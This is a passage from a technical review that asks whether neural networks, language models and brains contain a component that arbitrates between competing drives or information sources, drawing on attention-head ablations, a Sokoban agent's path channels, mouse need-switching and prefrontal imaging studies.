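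In a network without a selector, the heads might supply k only for the knowledge question. With k = 5 and v = 3, the margin for that question is 5 − 3 = 2. For the visual question, k is 0 and the margin is −3. Removing the heads makes the margin −3 for both questions, so only the knowledge-based answer flips.

In a network with a selector, k and v would have the same strengths under both questions, and the heads would set their weights. If the heads set the weights to 0.7 for k and 0.3 for v under the knowledge question, the margin is 3.5 − 0.9 = 2.6. If they leave the weights at their defaults of 0.2 and 0.8 under the visual question, the margin is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. Removing the heads restores the default weights under both questions, so again only the knowledge-based answer flips.

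The ablated group included the writing heads, which makes the result even less informative about selection. Removing the components that write an answer will usually remove the answer, whether or not anything upstream weighed it against another answer.

A second experiment in the same study suggests that the default is less absolute. Lietzow and colleagues kept the question fixed, varied the image between the original and altered colours, and selected heads again. In both Qwen-VL models and LLaVA-NeXT, ablating the new promoting heads flipped 9.0–40.6% of vision-based answers but only 0.5–3.8% of knowledge-based ones, which reverses the asymmetry. In the two PaliGemma models, knowledge-based answers were still more fragile. The researchers emphasize that even 40.6% is well below 68%, and so regard vision as the more robust source. That seems fair, but the reversal suggests that vision also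 has its own heads in three of the models, and that the asymmetry depends partly on how the experimenter chose the heads.

On balance, the evidence shows that knowledge-based answers depend on a small group of heads. These heads could be part of a pathway that supplies the knowledge, or they could act as a selector, and the evidence supports both explanations about equally well.

### A test on the routing heads alone

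To decide whether there is a selector, an experimenter would change only the routing heads, leave the writing heads working, and measure how sensitive the margin is to the visual signal, v. They could strengthen v by moving the activations at the image's positions slightly further from those for the original colour. In the example without a selector, strengthening v by 1 lowers the margin by 1 whether or not the routing heads are intact. With a selector, it lowers the margin by 0.3 while the routing heads are intact under the knowledge question, and by 0.8 once they are removed.

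The experimenter would also need to measure the sensitivity to k, because the routing heads might change the weight of the knowledge signal alone. Freezing the heads' outputs during both measurements would keep them from relaying the pushes. The heads would look like relays if the ratio of the two sensitivities stayed the same, and would be good candidates for a selector if it changed.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) shows how to change routing without directly editing the outputs of later heads. The experimenters injected a concept into a model's activations at one of ten positions, and the model had to report which one. They then forced a few router heads to attend to a token associated with a different position. On average, that position became the most frequent answer in all three models. The same edit could be used in Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT to turn the routing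 heads back towards the image when the model is asked the knowledge question. It would probably have little effect in PaliGemma, because those heads already attend mostly to the image.

As a next step, Lietzow and colleagues instead propose crossing the two questions with the two versions of each image and looking for an effect in the conflict condition beyond the sum of the separate effects. This would help separate the effect of the question from that of the conflict. But saturation can also produce such an excess, so the sensitivities would still be needed.

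Either experiment should test more than the last position. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used the same dataset with ten models, and in nine of them they replaced activations from a recoloured image with activations from the original. This flipped 0–1% of answers when done at the last position and 60–84% when done at every position. Most of the effect came from the image's positions. Lietzow and colleagues probably found larger effects at the last position because their main experiment swapped the question, not the image. They would have missed a component that changed the weight of the visual signal at the image's positions, and they accept that they may have underestimated earlier contributions.

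### Corrupted rules

An experiment on text-only models comes closer to the second measurement, the effect of one group of components on another. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four language models worked examples of a hidden rule and asked them to apply it. For example, "8 ? 6 = 14", "3 ? 5 = 8" and "9 ? 4 = 13" imply that the question mark means addition. A corrupted fourth example, "7 ? 2 = 5", implies subtraction. On average, one corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. When the corrupted example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from correct to wrong, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

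Jiao and colleagues identified two groups of heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend strongly to a particular example and change their output sharply when that example is corrupted. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, show the largest drop in direct support for the correct rule over the corrupted one after the corruption.

Masking either group usually improved performance on corrupted prompts, by up to 11.1% for vulnerability heads and 10.3% for susceptible heads. Masking random heads made it worse. But the gains never exceeded 2% for Qwen3-4B, and masking five vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B had essentially no effect.

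The evidence linking the two groups of heads comes from a case study. Masking vulnerability heads reduced the shift towards the corrupted rule in the top susceptible heads significantly more than masking random heads did. Jiao and colleagues call this test correlational. Masking is an intervention, so the result suggests that the later, susceptible heads depend on the earlier, vulnerability heads, but it doesn't show that masking improves the answers by changing the susceptible heads. To test that, an experimenter could mask the vulnerability heads while holding the susceptible heads at the values they had on the corrupted prompt. If most of the improvement disappeared, it must have depended on the change in the susceptible heads.

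Even then, the vulnerability heads might only relay evidence. They attend to the corrupted example, so masking them may just keep its evidence from reaching the late layers. A component that changes the weight of each drive would also alter the influence of evidence that doesn't pass through it. An experimenter could add another correct example in a position that the vulnerability heads barely attend to, and measure how far it moves the margin with and without masking. If the heads only relay the corrupted rule, the extra example should move the margin by the same amount in both cases, apart from any effect of saturation or normalization.

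## Testing for a comparison between the drives

An arbiter may not need a question or other context to set the drives' weights, because it can compare the drives themselves. To find such a component, an experimenter has to strengthen one drive until it overtakes the other and record what happens along the way.

A component that selects between drives by comparing them must receive both signals, so its activity should change when either drive changes and the other stays the same. It should also turn a small difference between the drives into a large one and suppress the losing signal. If the network carries activations over from one moment to the next, the outcome near a tie may also depend on which drive was ahead before. Weaker kinds of interaction produce some of these effects too, even in a network of only two units.

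### Two units that inhibit each other

Let unit 1 receive an input u1 from one drive and unit 2 an input u2 from the other. Each unit subtracts w times the other's output from its own input, and neither output can fall below zero:

x1 = max(0, u1 − w·x2)

x2 = max(0, u2 − w·x1)

Each output moves gradually towards the value on the right until both stop changing. Suppose the inputs are 1.0 and 0.9.

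With w = 0.5, both units stay active. Solving the two equations gives x1 = (1.0 − 0.5 × 0.9)/(1 − 0.5²) = 0.73 and x2 = 0.53. The outputs differ by 0.2, twice as much as the inputs. As long as both units are active,

x1 − x2 = (u1 − u2)/(1 − w)

so with w = 0.8 the difference would grow from 0.1 to 0.5. But this is only a subtraction multiplied by a constant. If x1 − x2 is the decision margin, the drives don't interact at all, and even a fivefold amplification is no evidence of selection.

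With w = 1.5, one unit silences the other. When unit 1 is at 1.0, it subtracts 1.5 from unit 2's input of 0.9, so unit 2 falls to zero and no longer inhibits unit 1. The reverse outcome is also stable, because unit 2 at 0.9 subtracts 1.35 from unit 1's input of 1.0. If both units start with low activity, unit 2 wins if it starts more than 0.2 ahead of unit 1, and unit 1 wins if unit 2's lead is smaller.

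Curto, Geneson and Morrison (2018), in *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks*, work out when one of two units with equal inputs can win outright. A unit can do so only if it inhibits the other with a weight greater than 1. If both weights exceed 1, either unit can win. If only one does, the unit that inhibits more strongly wins from every starting state.

Unequal weights can produce a winner without a fair comparison. Suppose unit 1 inhibits unit 2 with a weight of 1.5, and unit 2 inhibits unit 1 with a weight of 0.5. Unit 1 then silences unit 2 even when unit 1's input is 0.7 and unit 2's is 1.0.

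### Telling mild inhibition from selection

The table shows the outputs of units 1 and 2 in five tests. The inputs are 1.0 and 0.9 and both units start at zero, except where the table gives another value.

| Test | w = 0.5 | w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.73 and 0.53 | 1.0 and 0 |
| Raise the weaker input to 0.95 | 0.70 and 0.60 | 1.0 and 0 |
| Start unit 2 at 0.3 | 0.73 and 0.53 | 0 and 0.9 |
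| Cut the inhibition in both directions | 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.0 and 0.9 |
| Cut only unit 1's inhibition of unit 2 | 0.55 and 0.9 | 0 and 0.9 |

The simplest way to distinguish selection from mild inhibition is to raise the weaker drive's input. This lowers the margin under mild inhibition, but under selection the margin doesn't change until the weaker drive overtakes the stronger one. Saturation can also make the margin insensitive to the weaker drive, but it makes the margin insensitive to the stronger drive as well. Under selection, raising the stronger drive's input by 0.1 still raises the margin by 0.1.

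Cutting the inhibitory connections between the units shows why the losing unit is silent. If its rival was suppressing it, its output returns to 0.9, but if it never received a signal, its output stays at zero. Cutting the connections is more informative than removing the rival, because removing the rival would also change the output of a unit that is only a linear counterweight to it. The experimenter should cut the connections in both directions, because when w = 1.5, cutting only the inhibition onto the losing unit lets it suppress its rival instead.

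The starting state matters only near a tie. With w = 1.5 and u1 fixed at 1.0, if an experimenter slowly raised u2 from 0.5, unit 1 would keep winning until u2 passed 1.5. If the experimenter then lowered u2, unit 2 would keep winning until u2 fell below 0.67. Between 0.67 and 1.5, the winner depends on the direction of the sweep.

Plain addition can imitate this if the network tends to repeat its last choice. Suppose the margin is a − b, plus 0.5 after a move towards the cheese or minus 0.5 after a move towards the corner. With a cheese drive of 3 and a corner drive of 2.8, the margin is 0.7 in the first case and −0.3 in the second, so either drive can win. But raising the corner drive by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.1 in both cases, which it would not do under winner-takes-all selection.

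Not finding such a history effect is weak evidence against a comparison. A network can compute the larger of two drives in a single pass, as in the ReLU example in the first section, and in that case no earlier state exists to affect the result.

### How a Sokoban network stores a plan

The best-documented winner-takes-all mechanism in a trained agent comes from a network that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied this network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs its three layers three times, and each run is called a "tick".

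The network stores its plan in what the researchers call path channels. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will later move right. The researchers classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the gap.

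The researchers made the agent take a different action of their choosing in 86.3% of cases by altering activations in the box-movement channels. Altering the agent-movement channels worked in only 53.2% of cases. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the test including moments when the agent was pushing a box, when those channels have no effect.

The network extends its plans using kernels, small grids of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every square. Some kernels copy an activation to the next square in the channel's direction, which extends a path forwards from a box. Others extend a path backwards from a target. Weaker "turn" kernels pass the activation to a channel for another direction, so a path mostly goes straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels carry back along the path, erasing it.

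A path can therefore disappear because it hit a wall, without being compared with another path. In one level, a path ran into a wall, and the negative activation weakened it back to an earlier junction. An alternative that the first path had been suppressing then took over. When the researchers made the activations near the wall positive, the network kept the impossible path. An investigator who only watched one path fade and another grow could easily mistake this pruning for a comparison.

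### Two equally good paths

To isolate the comparison, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appeared in the channels at the first step, with similar activations for "down" and "right" on the box's square. Over the next two steps, the slightly stronger direction became dominant and the other faded.

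The researchers traced this suppression to weights between the short-term path channels, which mostly cover the next ten moves. At each square, the channels for one direction subtract from those for the others, and a saturating curve then widens the gap. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" box channels to zero in one constructed level, both paths stayed active. This is the test of cutting the inhibition in both directions, and it is strong evidence that these connections caused the suppression in that level. It is less clear how often they decide the outcome in other levels, since the ablation was demonstrated on only one.

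A signal suppressed in one part of the network may survive in another. If one box must cross a square moving right and another must later cross it moving down, a long-term channel holds the later move. The short-term "right" channel keeps the short-term "down" channel inactive until the first move is over, and then the stored plan moves into the "down" channel. The long-term channels don't take part in this competition. The inhibition therefore helps to order compatible moves as well as to choose between rival ones.

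The starting state also affects the result. In another level, one path was 13 squares long and the other 7. The researchers began the run with both paths already drawn in the network's activations, except for the last two squares of each. The network chose the longer path, whose activation was stronger when it arrived. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter path.

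This experiment shows that the stronger option need not be the better one, because the comparison is between activations rather than path lengths. It is weaker evidence for the kind of history dependence in the two-unit example, because drawing a path in advance also changes the signal being compared and so may have given that path a stronger input as well as a head start.

### What the weights show

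Taufeeque and colleagues followed the relevant weights through training. By the end, the average weight from a direction to itself was about +0.5, and the average weight between different directions was about −0.2. The pattern was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, less than 1% of the total.

To date its appearance, they calculated

(self − cross)/(|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight within a direction and "cross" is the average weight between directions. They treat a value of +1 as the ideal winner-takes-all structure. But the formula gives +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small both are. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 score as high as 0.5 and −0.2, so the measure can't tell selection from mild inhibition.

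The average weights don't settle whether selection occurs, either. If each unit in the two-unit example also excited itself with a weight of 0.5, either unit would need an inhibitory weight of more than 0.5 to silence an equal rival, and a weight of 0.2 would leave both active. This calculation can't predict the real network's behaviour, because that network has several channels for each direction and passes their signals through gates that multiply one another, but it does show why the case for selection rests more on the ablation than on the weights.

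The same caution applies to the replication. The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points and found similar weights. In the text, they report the pattern in "most networks", with weights between directions that are "negative or weaker", but in a figure caption they report it in all of them. A weight that is weaker but still positive would not inhibit anything. The replication supports the view that this structure develops reliably, but the researchers compared only the weights and didn't repeat the ablation.

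The comparison is also slightly biased. The "down" channels reinforce themselves more than the "right" channels do, which breaks ties in favour of "down". Taufeeque and colleagues found that moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes changed the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

### Plans for one goal

The Sokoban mechanism selects between plans for one goal, not between drives. Both paths bring the same box to the same target, whereas the maze agent's conflict is between different destinations.

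The choice of which of the four boxes to push next would be a closer parallel to competing drives. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues say that their account doesn't explain how or when the agent switches. Even so, their network shows that reinforcement learning can produce a real comparison between alternatives, and their ablation is a good template for a test on two drives.

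### Hungry and thirsty mice

Experiments on animals come closer to a conflict between drives. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave 15 mice that were both hungry and thirsty hundreds of choices between liquid food and water. The direction of a mouse's first lick decided which it received. If the mice had compared their needs before each choice, they should have satisfied the greater need until the two were equal and then alternated.

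Mice that were both hungry and thirsty chose the same reward in long runs and switched suddenly. When the two needs were nearly balanced, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. Across all trials, the last choice predicted the next one better than the strengths of the needs did. Part of that advantage may arise because the researchers measured each need by how much food or water a mouse went on to consume before it stopped.

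Richman and colleagues argue against a direct comparison of needs. In their model, brain activity drifts across a landscape with one valley for food and another for water. A stronger need deepens its valley, and random fluctuations sometimes move the activity from one valley to the other. Two results support this model. Activity across many brain regions predicted a mouse's choice before the cue that started the trial. When the researchers stimulated thirst neurons in hungry mice, the mice only sometimes switched to water.

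These results are hard to reconcile with a comparator that starts from zero on every trial, and they fit mutual inhibition with a memory much better. With w = 1.5, the two-unit circuit also has two stable states, and a stronger input makes the state it favors harder to leave. With enough random noise, the circuit would also produce long runs and sudden switches. An investigator who expected the stronger drive to win every close contest might therefore reject a circuit that does compare the drives.

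### Reliability signals in the prefrontal cortex

Brain-imaging studies have looked for a comparison between two ways of learning. A model-free system learns the value of an action from past rewards, much as a habit forms. A model-based system uses knowledge of what leads to what, and so can plan. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty proposed in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (2014) that the brain arbitrates between the two systems. Kim, Park and colleagues tested an extended version of the theory in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (2019).

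In the later experiment, people made two choices in a row to win coloured tokens whose cash value changed from trial to trial. Sometimes a choice led to its usual result 90% of the time, and sometimes the two possible results were equally likely, which made planning less reliable. The second choice offered either two or four options.

The researchers estimated the model-free system's reliability from its recent errors in predicting rewards, and the model-based system's from its recent errors in predicting what would follow an action. A computational model used these reliabilities to weight the two systems' values and combine them. This resembles a context gate, except that both systems guide actions toward the same reward, so here too the competition is not between drives.

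Among the 22 people scanned, activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, a region low on the side of the front of the brain, rose with the reliability of each system. It followed the larger of the two reliabilities most closely, as Lee and colleagues had also found. The two reliabilities were only weakly correlated, so the region's link to one is unlikely to be a by-product of its link to the other. Information about both systems therefore seems to reach the region, which is the first requirement for a comparison.

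Winner-takes-all selection would also produce activity that tracks the larger signal. A scanner measures the combined activity of many neurons, which corresponds to x1 + x2 in the two-unit example. With w = 1.5 and the stronger unit winning, the total is 1.0 whether the weaker input is 0.6 or 0.9. With w = 0.5, the same increase in the weaker input raises the total from 1.07 to 1.27.

But you can't tell from the larger value alone which system should be in control. If the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, the maximum is 0.8 whichever system has it. The network must also represent which system has the higher reliability.

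A correlation can't show that the region controls anything. A scoreboard can display the highest score, but unplugging it doesn't change who wins. The region might set the weights, receive a copy of a decision made elsewhere, or track something related to reliability, such as a person's confidence. Kim and colleagues compared 117 versions of their model, all of which included arbitration. The comparison could therefore show which version fitted best, but not whether this region does the arbitrating.

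They also found that the region's response to reliability was weaker when people had four options instead of two. Context therefore affects the signal too, which suggests that the region does more than compare.

Evidence of control requires an intervention. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* reports arbitration signals that overlap with the same region in a different task, but this is again a correlation. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* uses lesions in monkeys, which can test what a region contributes. *Selective alteration of human value decisions with medial frontal tDCS* reports that people chose the more valuable option 8 percentage points less often after a weak electric current was applied over the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the middle of the front of the brain. Stimulating a lateral prefrontal area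 caused no significant drop.

A model in which competing signals settle into one of several stable states had predicted the drop. The result is evidence that the medial region affects choices, but the current could have made the value signals noisier before any comparison. The choice was also between two options, not between two learning systems.

A more direct test of the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex would be to disturb it when the planning and habit systems are almost equally reliable. If the region sets the weights of the two systems, disturbing it should shift the balance between planning and habit while each system's own predictions stay as accurate as before.

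## Checking whether the same site acts across tasks, prompts and models

A component can pass the earlier tests on one kind of conflict by accident, as in the earlier example where one unit happened to respond to both the context and the cheese signal. Testing a different conflict can reveal this. If the mouse has to choose between a key and the corner, there is no particular reason for the same unit to respond to the key signal, so the effect should move to another unit or disappear. An arbiter that weighs any drives in conflict should keep working.

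Some components, such as the final normalization, act everywhere without selecting anything. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found a less obvious example among attention heads. About 1.4% of the heads in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model mattered for reproducing memorized text in every domain, although reciting a memorized passage needn't involve any conflict. The heads that mattered mostly differed between domains, and they differed more in larger models.

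A real arbiter, however, may act on only one pair of drives. Training might produce a gate between the cheese and corner drives that has no effect on keys, and an investigator who expected it to act on every conflict would wrongly reject it.

Finding the same site across tasks is evidence of a dedicated arbitration circuit only if the site also has a specific effect on selection between the competing drives. If removing the site lowers accuracy by 30 points whether or not the drives conflict, finding the same drop on ten more tasks would only confirm that the network depends on it.

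### Two heads in GPT-2

Other groups have retested one claim about competing mechanisms on new prompts and models. The claim comes from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which tested the language model GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact, "Apple", or copy the false answer, "Google". It copied the false answer on about 96% of the prompts.

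Two late heads out of the model's 144, L10H7 and L11H10 (head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, counting from zero), supplied 33% and 37% of all the direct support for the fact over the false answer. Ablating both cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, and making both attend five times as strongly to the false answer raised that share to about 50%.

A small selector could have these effects, but the heads' outputs suggest a simpler mechanism. Both heads attend mainly to the false answer and lower its logit, and neither promotes the fact. Ortu and colleagues concluded that when the model outputs the fact, it does so mostly by suppressing the false answer.

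### What L10H7 does in ordinary text

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already studied L10H7 on ordinary web text. They found that when earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head's main role is to respond by attending back to that appearance and lowering the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and L10H7 lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

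To find out how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. The change was 23.1% as large as when they removed the head's whole direct effect, so copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of that effect.

L10H7 therefore acts on far more varied text than any set of conflict prompts contains, but this breadth isn't evidence of arbitration. Most of its effect on the model's loss passes directly to the logits, which makes it a voter. It is also a counterweight to copying, because removing the components that copy leaves it with nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues used a task where the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names, and ablated the three main heads that copy the right name. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed.

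### The swap test

In the original conflict prompts, the answer the model can copy from the prompt is always false, so a head that favours facts would have the same effect as one that suppresses copying. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by putting the true answer in the prompt instead.

The table shows why this helps, using an example in which memory adds 3 to the fact's logit and copying adds 6 to the logit of whatever the prompt states. The head contributes 1 normally and 5 when an experimenter boosts it fivefold.

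| What the head does | Fact's logit minus false answer's, when the prompt states the false answer | Fact's logit, when the prompt states the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Suppresses any copied word | −2 → 2 | 8 → 4 |
| Suppresses only falsehoods | −2 → 2 | 9 → 9 |
| Promotes facts | −2 → 2 | 10 → 14 |

Boosting the heads made factual answers less common when the prompt stated the fact. GPT-2 gave the fact less than 90% of the time with a fivefold boost and less than 70% with a tenfold boost. When Campregher and colleagues boosted three similar heads tenfold in the larger model Pythia-6.9B, it also gave the fact less than 70% of the time. Its other answers were mostly "the" or "also". These results fit only the first row of the table, which suggests that the heads suppress copying in general rather than favor facts.

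When the prompt states the fact, memory and copying agree, so there is no conflict to settle. The heads still oppose the copied word in this case, but the test doesn't show whether they oppose it as strongly as when memory and copying conflict. McDougall and colleagues also say that they can't explain exactly when or how much L10H7 suppresses copying. If it suppresses copying more when the model firmly remembers a different answer, it might still be arbitrating between memory and copying. An experimenter could check by keeping the copying signal constant and comparing facts that the model recalls strongly with facts that it recalls weakly. If the suppression is the same for both, a simple counterweight to copying is enough to explain the head.

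### New wordings, subjects and a newer model

Another weakness of the original prompts is that the subject of the sentence often contained the true answer. Campregher and colleagues found this in 62.3% of the prompts for GPT-2. With a tenfold boost, the model gave the true answer 71% of the time on these prompts and only 23% of the time on the rest. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, give the example "Honda Aviator". The model can copy "Honda" from the product's name, so the competition may be between two words in the prompt instead of between the prompt and memory. The boost applied only to attention on the false answer, so the model could still copy the true answer from the subject.

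Dotsinski and colleagues also sorted the prompts by subject. Over half were about vehicles or computers, where product names often begin with the company's name. With the heads boosted fivefold, factual answers won in those two subjects and in internet and telecoms, but false answers still won in all the others. The 50% average therefore came largely from the choice of prompts.

Dotsinski and colleagues found that rewording the prompt could raise GPT-2's share of factual answers about as much as boosting the heads did. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", the share rose from 4.98% to 49.8% without any intervention. Boosting the heads on the original wording had raised it to 46.15%. Replacing "Redefine" with another opening word had a smaller effect, and the share ranged from 1.9% for "Review" to 6.4% for "Assess".

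Despite this sensitivity to wording, the heads seem to have done the same thing in both cases, against copying drives of different strengths. A question gives the model no repeated phrase to continue, so the copying drive is probably weaker from the start. Boosting the heads on the questions still reduced copying. Of the answers that were either the fact or the false answer, 94% were then the fact, although about a third of all answers were neither.

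The claim held up less well in Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly supported the false answer, while several heads shared the support for the fact. Switching off the first head, or boosting the two heads that most supported the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama may spread this work across more heads, but the method may also have missed important heads, including any weight-changers, because it measures only direct contributions to the logits.

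Averaging over subjects can also hide influential heads. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that the head L24H5 supported the false answer when the answers were places and the true one when they were languages. Its average effect over the whole dataset was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so anyone ranking heads by average effect would have discarded it.

A head can also matter on one prompt without its output being useful in another. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined eight heads and groups of heads that models needed on a given prompt. Patching their outputs into a different prompt never transferred the computation cleanly. When a patch did help, control patches from prompts that called for the same computation had just as large an effect, so the improvement wasn't specific to the computation.

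### Heads that serve both memory and context

Earlier work on conflicts of this kind divided heads into "memory heads" and "context heads". Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the division depends on the conflict. They gave Gemma, a small language model, either a single false sentence about a country's capital or a persuasive paragraph making the same claim.

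They then removed, one at a time, the four heads with the largest effects on the single-sentence prompts. Two of them had the opposite effect when the model read the paragraph. For instance, removing head 3 of layer 9 raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 on the single-sentence prompts and lowered it by 0.17 on the paragraph. The probability of the remembered answer moved in the opposite direction each time, so the reversal doesn't come from a third answer gaining or losing probability.

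Results for whole layers are less convincing. Removing almost any layer's attention or MLP output lowered the probability of the remembered answer on prompts without a conflict and raised it on prompts with the paragraph. But with the paragraph, that probability started at only 0.03, so it had almost no room to fall. The two heads whose effects reversed are stronger evidence, because the effects of the other two kept the same sign on the same prompts. Measuring logits would show how much the limits of the probability scale contributed to the reversals.

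Li and colleagues attribute the reversals to differences in what the heads receive from earlier layers. A counterweight could reverse in this way without comparing anything, like the component that reversed in the section on compensation. Still, the reversals mean that a label such as "memory head" describes a head's effect on one set of prompts and may be wrong for another.

Li and colleagues used this to build a better steering method, which keeps only heads whose effects have the desired sign in every type of conflict. That is sensible for steering, but the heads' consistency on the prompts used to select them is not evidence of a general arbiter, because they were selected for it. To count as evidence, the consistency would have to appear on types of conflict not used in the selection.

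### When the drive recurs instead of the arbiter

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, ran a test closer to this in Llama 3.1 8B. They studied how a true but irrelevant statement distracts the model. For example, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", the model is more likely to name Tokyo as the capital of China. Their prompts covered 19 types of relation in four families, such as parts and wholes. For each type, they searched for the 80 heads whose removal best restored the model's preference for the correct answer, then tried removing the same heads on the other types.

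Removing the heads counteracted the distraction most on their own type of relation. A recovery of 1 means that the removal exactly cancelled the distraction. Compared with the average for the same target, recovery was 0.512 higher on the same type, 0.069 higher on other types in the same family and 0.054 lower on types in different families.

Searches on different relations kept finding many of the same heads, so the below-average figure doesn't mean that the heads failed on other families. A set of 80 heads found from a mixture of relations achieved an average recovery of 1.46, slightly more than the 1.40 for sets found on the exact relation. Heads that the searches rarely rediscovered achieved only 0.08. The effect also required many heads, since the top 20 from the mixed search recovered only 0.21. This fits the weak specialization that Dotsinski and colleagues saw in the same model.

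All 19 conflicts involve the same drive, copying from the prompt, so the heads that carry it should recur whatever the prompts are about, even if there is no general arbiter. Removing the shared heads also did more than cancel the distraction, since recovery was 1.46. That is what one would expect from removing part of the copying machinery, though it doesn't rule out a component that weighs copying against recall. An investigator therefore has to replace the drives as well as vary the subject matter, preferably one drive at a time.

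The work by Jiao and colleagues on corrupted examples has the same problem. In Qwen3-4B, arithmetic rules and a task with invented words shared 10 of their top 20 susceptible heads (the late heads that shift towards the corrupted rule), but only 4 of their top 20 vulnerability heads, which attend to the corrupted example. Removing the top ten susceptible heads identified on the word task improved performance on corrupted arithmetic prompts by an average of 3.8% across models. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence of a general mechanism for resolving conflicts late in the network. Because both tasks pit correct examples against a corrupted one, the results are equally consistent with late heads that write out whatever rule the earlier layers favour.

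The same arrangement may also recur with different components. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared six instruction-following tasks. In all six, attention heads mostly combined and routed information, while neurons stored the relevant knowledge and carried out the instruction. But neurons found on one task usually worked best on that task. If arbitration follows this pattern, a network might settle several conflicts in similar ways with different components, and a search for one shared site would miss the similarity.

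### The same recipe in other models

Head 7 of layer 10 in one network has no fixed counterpart in another, so researchers can't match heads across models by number. They can instead repeat the whole search in each model and see whether it finds components with the same role. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, did this for four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu chose heads by what they attend to, ablated them, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

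The same method worked in every model, but it found different circuits. When the task was to choose the correct name from two, ablating heads that attend to the previous word cut Pythia 1B's accuracy by 82 percentage points. Ablating the same kind of head raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo 1B and 26 points in OLMoE. OLMo depended most on heads that attend to the wrong name, while OLMoE depended most on heads that attend to the correct one. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main group of heads with a similar effect.

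One kind of head did recur across tasks within OLMoE, where heads that attend to the previous word were the most important group on three of the four tasks. Ablating them cut accuracy by 6 points on comparing years, 38 on remembering who lives where and 58 on continuing sequences such as the days of the week. The sequence task has no built-in rival answer, so these heads look like general machinery for tracking position. An investigator who counted only recurrence might mistake them for an arbiter.

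Xu also shows why comparisons between models should include the margin. Ablating OLMoE's wrong-name heads barely changed its accuracy but cut the average lead of the right name over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. Counting only flipped answers would suggest that wrong-name heads matter in OLMo but not in OLMoE.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared how Pythia and Qwen2.5 recall facts. For the facts that Pythia-6.9B knew, ablating 4 heads did 80% of the possible damage to accuracy. For the easier facts that all three sizes of Pythia knew, reaching 80% took 93 heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating one head was enough for both sets. The circuit therefore seemed to change with difficulty in Pythia but not in Qwen, which Venkatesh attributes to Qwen's heads sharing some of their parameters.

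The contrast is probably weaker than it looks. The easier facts made up 230 of the 330 that Qwen2.5-7B knew, but only 84 of the 357 that Pythia-6.9B knew, so Qwen's two sets were much more alike. The two families also received differently worded prompts, and Venkatesh accepts that differences in training could explain the results. Qwen's single head is in the first attention layer, where removing almost any component can badly damage performance. In OLMo, Xu found that ablating five random heads from that layer cut accuracy on sequences by an average of 57.5 points, compared with 80.5 for the heads chosen by the recipe.

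Both comparisons make it unlikely that an arbiter found in one model will be in the same place, or even be the same kind of head, in another, although neither tested for an arbiter. The vision-language experiments also support this conclusion, since heads shifted their attention between image and text in Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT but hardly at all in PaliGemma.

### A shared region in the human brain

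Brain imaging provides a rare case in which two kinds of arbitration seem to share a location. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, volunteers predicted whether the next card would be blue or green, and could rely on an adviser shown on video or on the results of earlier draws. The reliability of each source changed during the task. The researchers modelled the weight of the advice as its precision divided by the total precision of both sources, plus an adjustment for each person's general trust in the adviser. If the advice had a precision of 6 and the person's own experience a precision of 2, its weight would be 6/8, or 0.75, before the adjustment.

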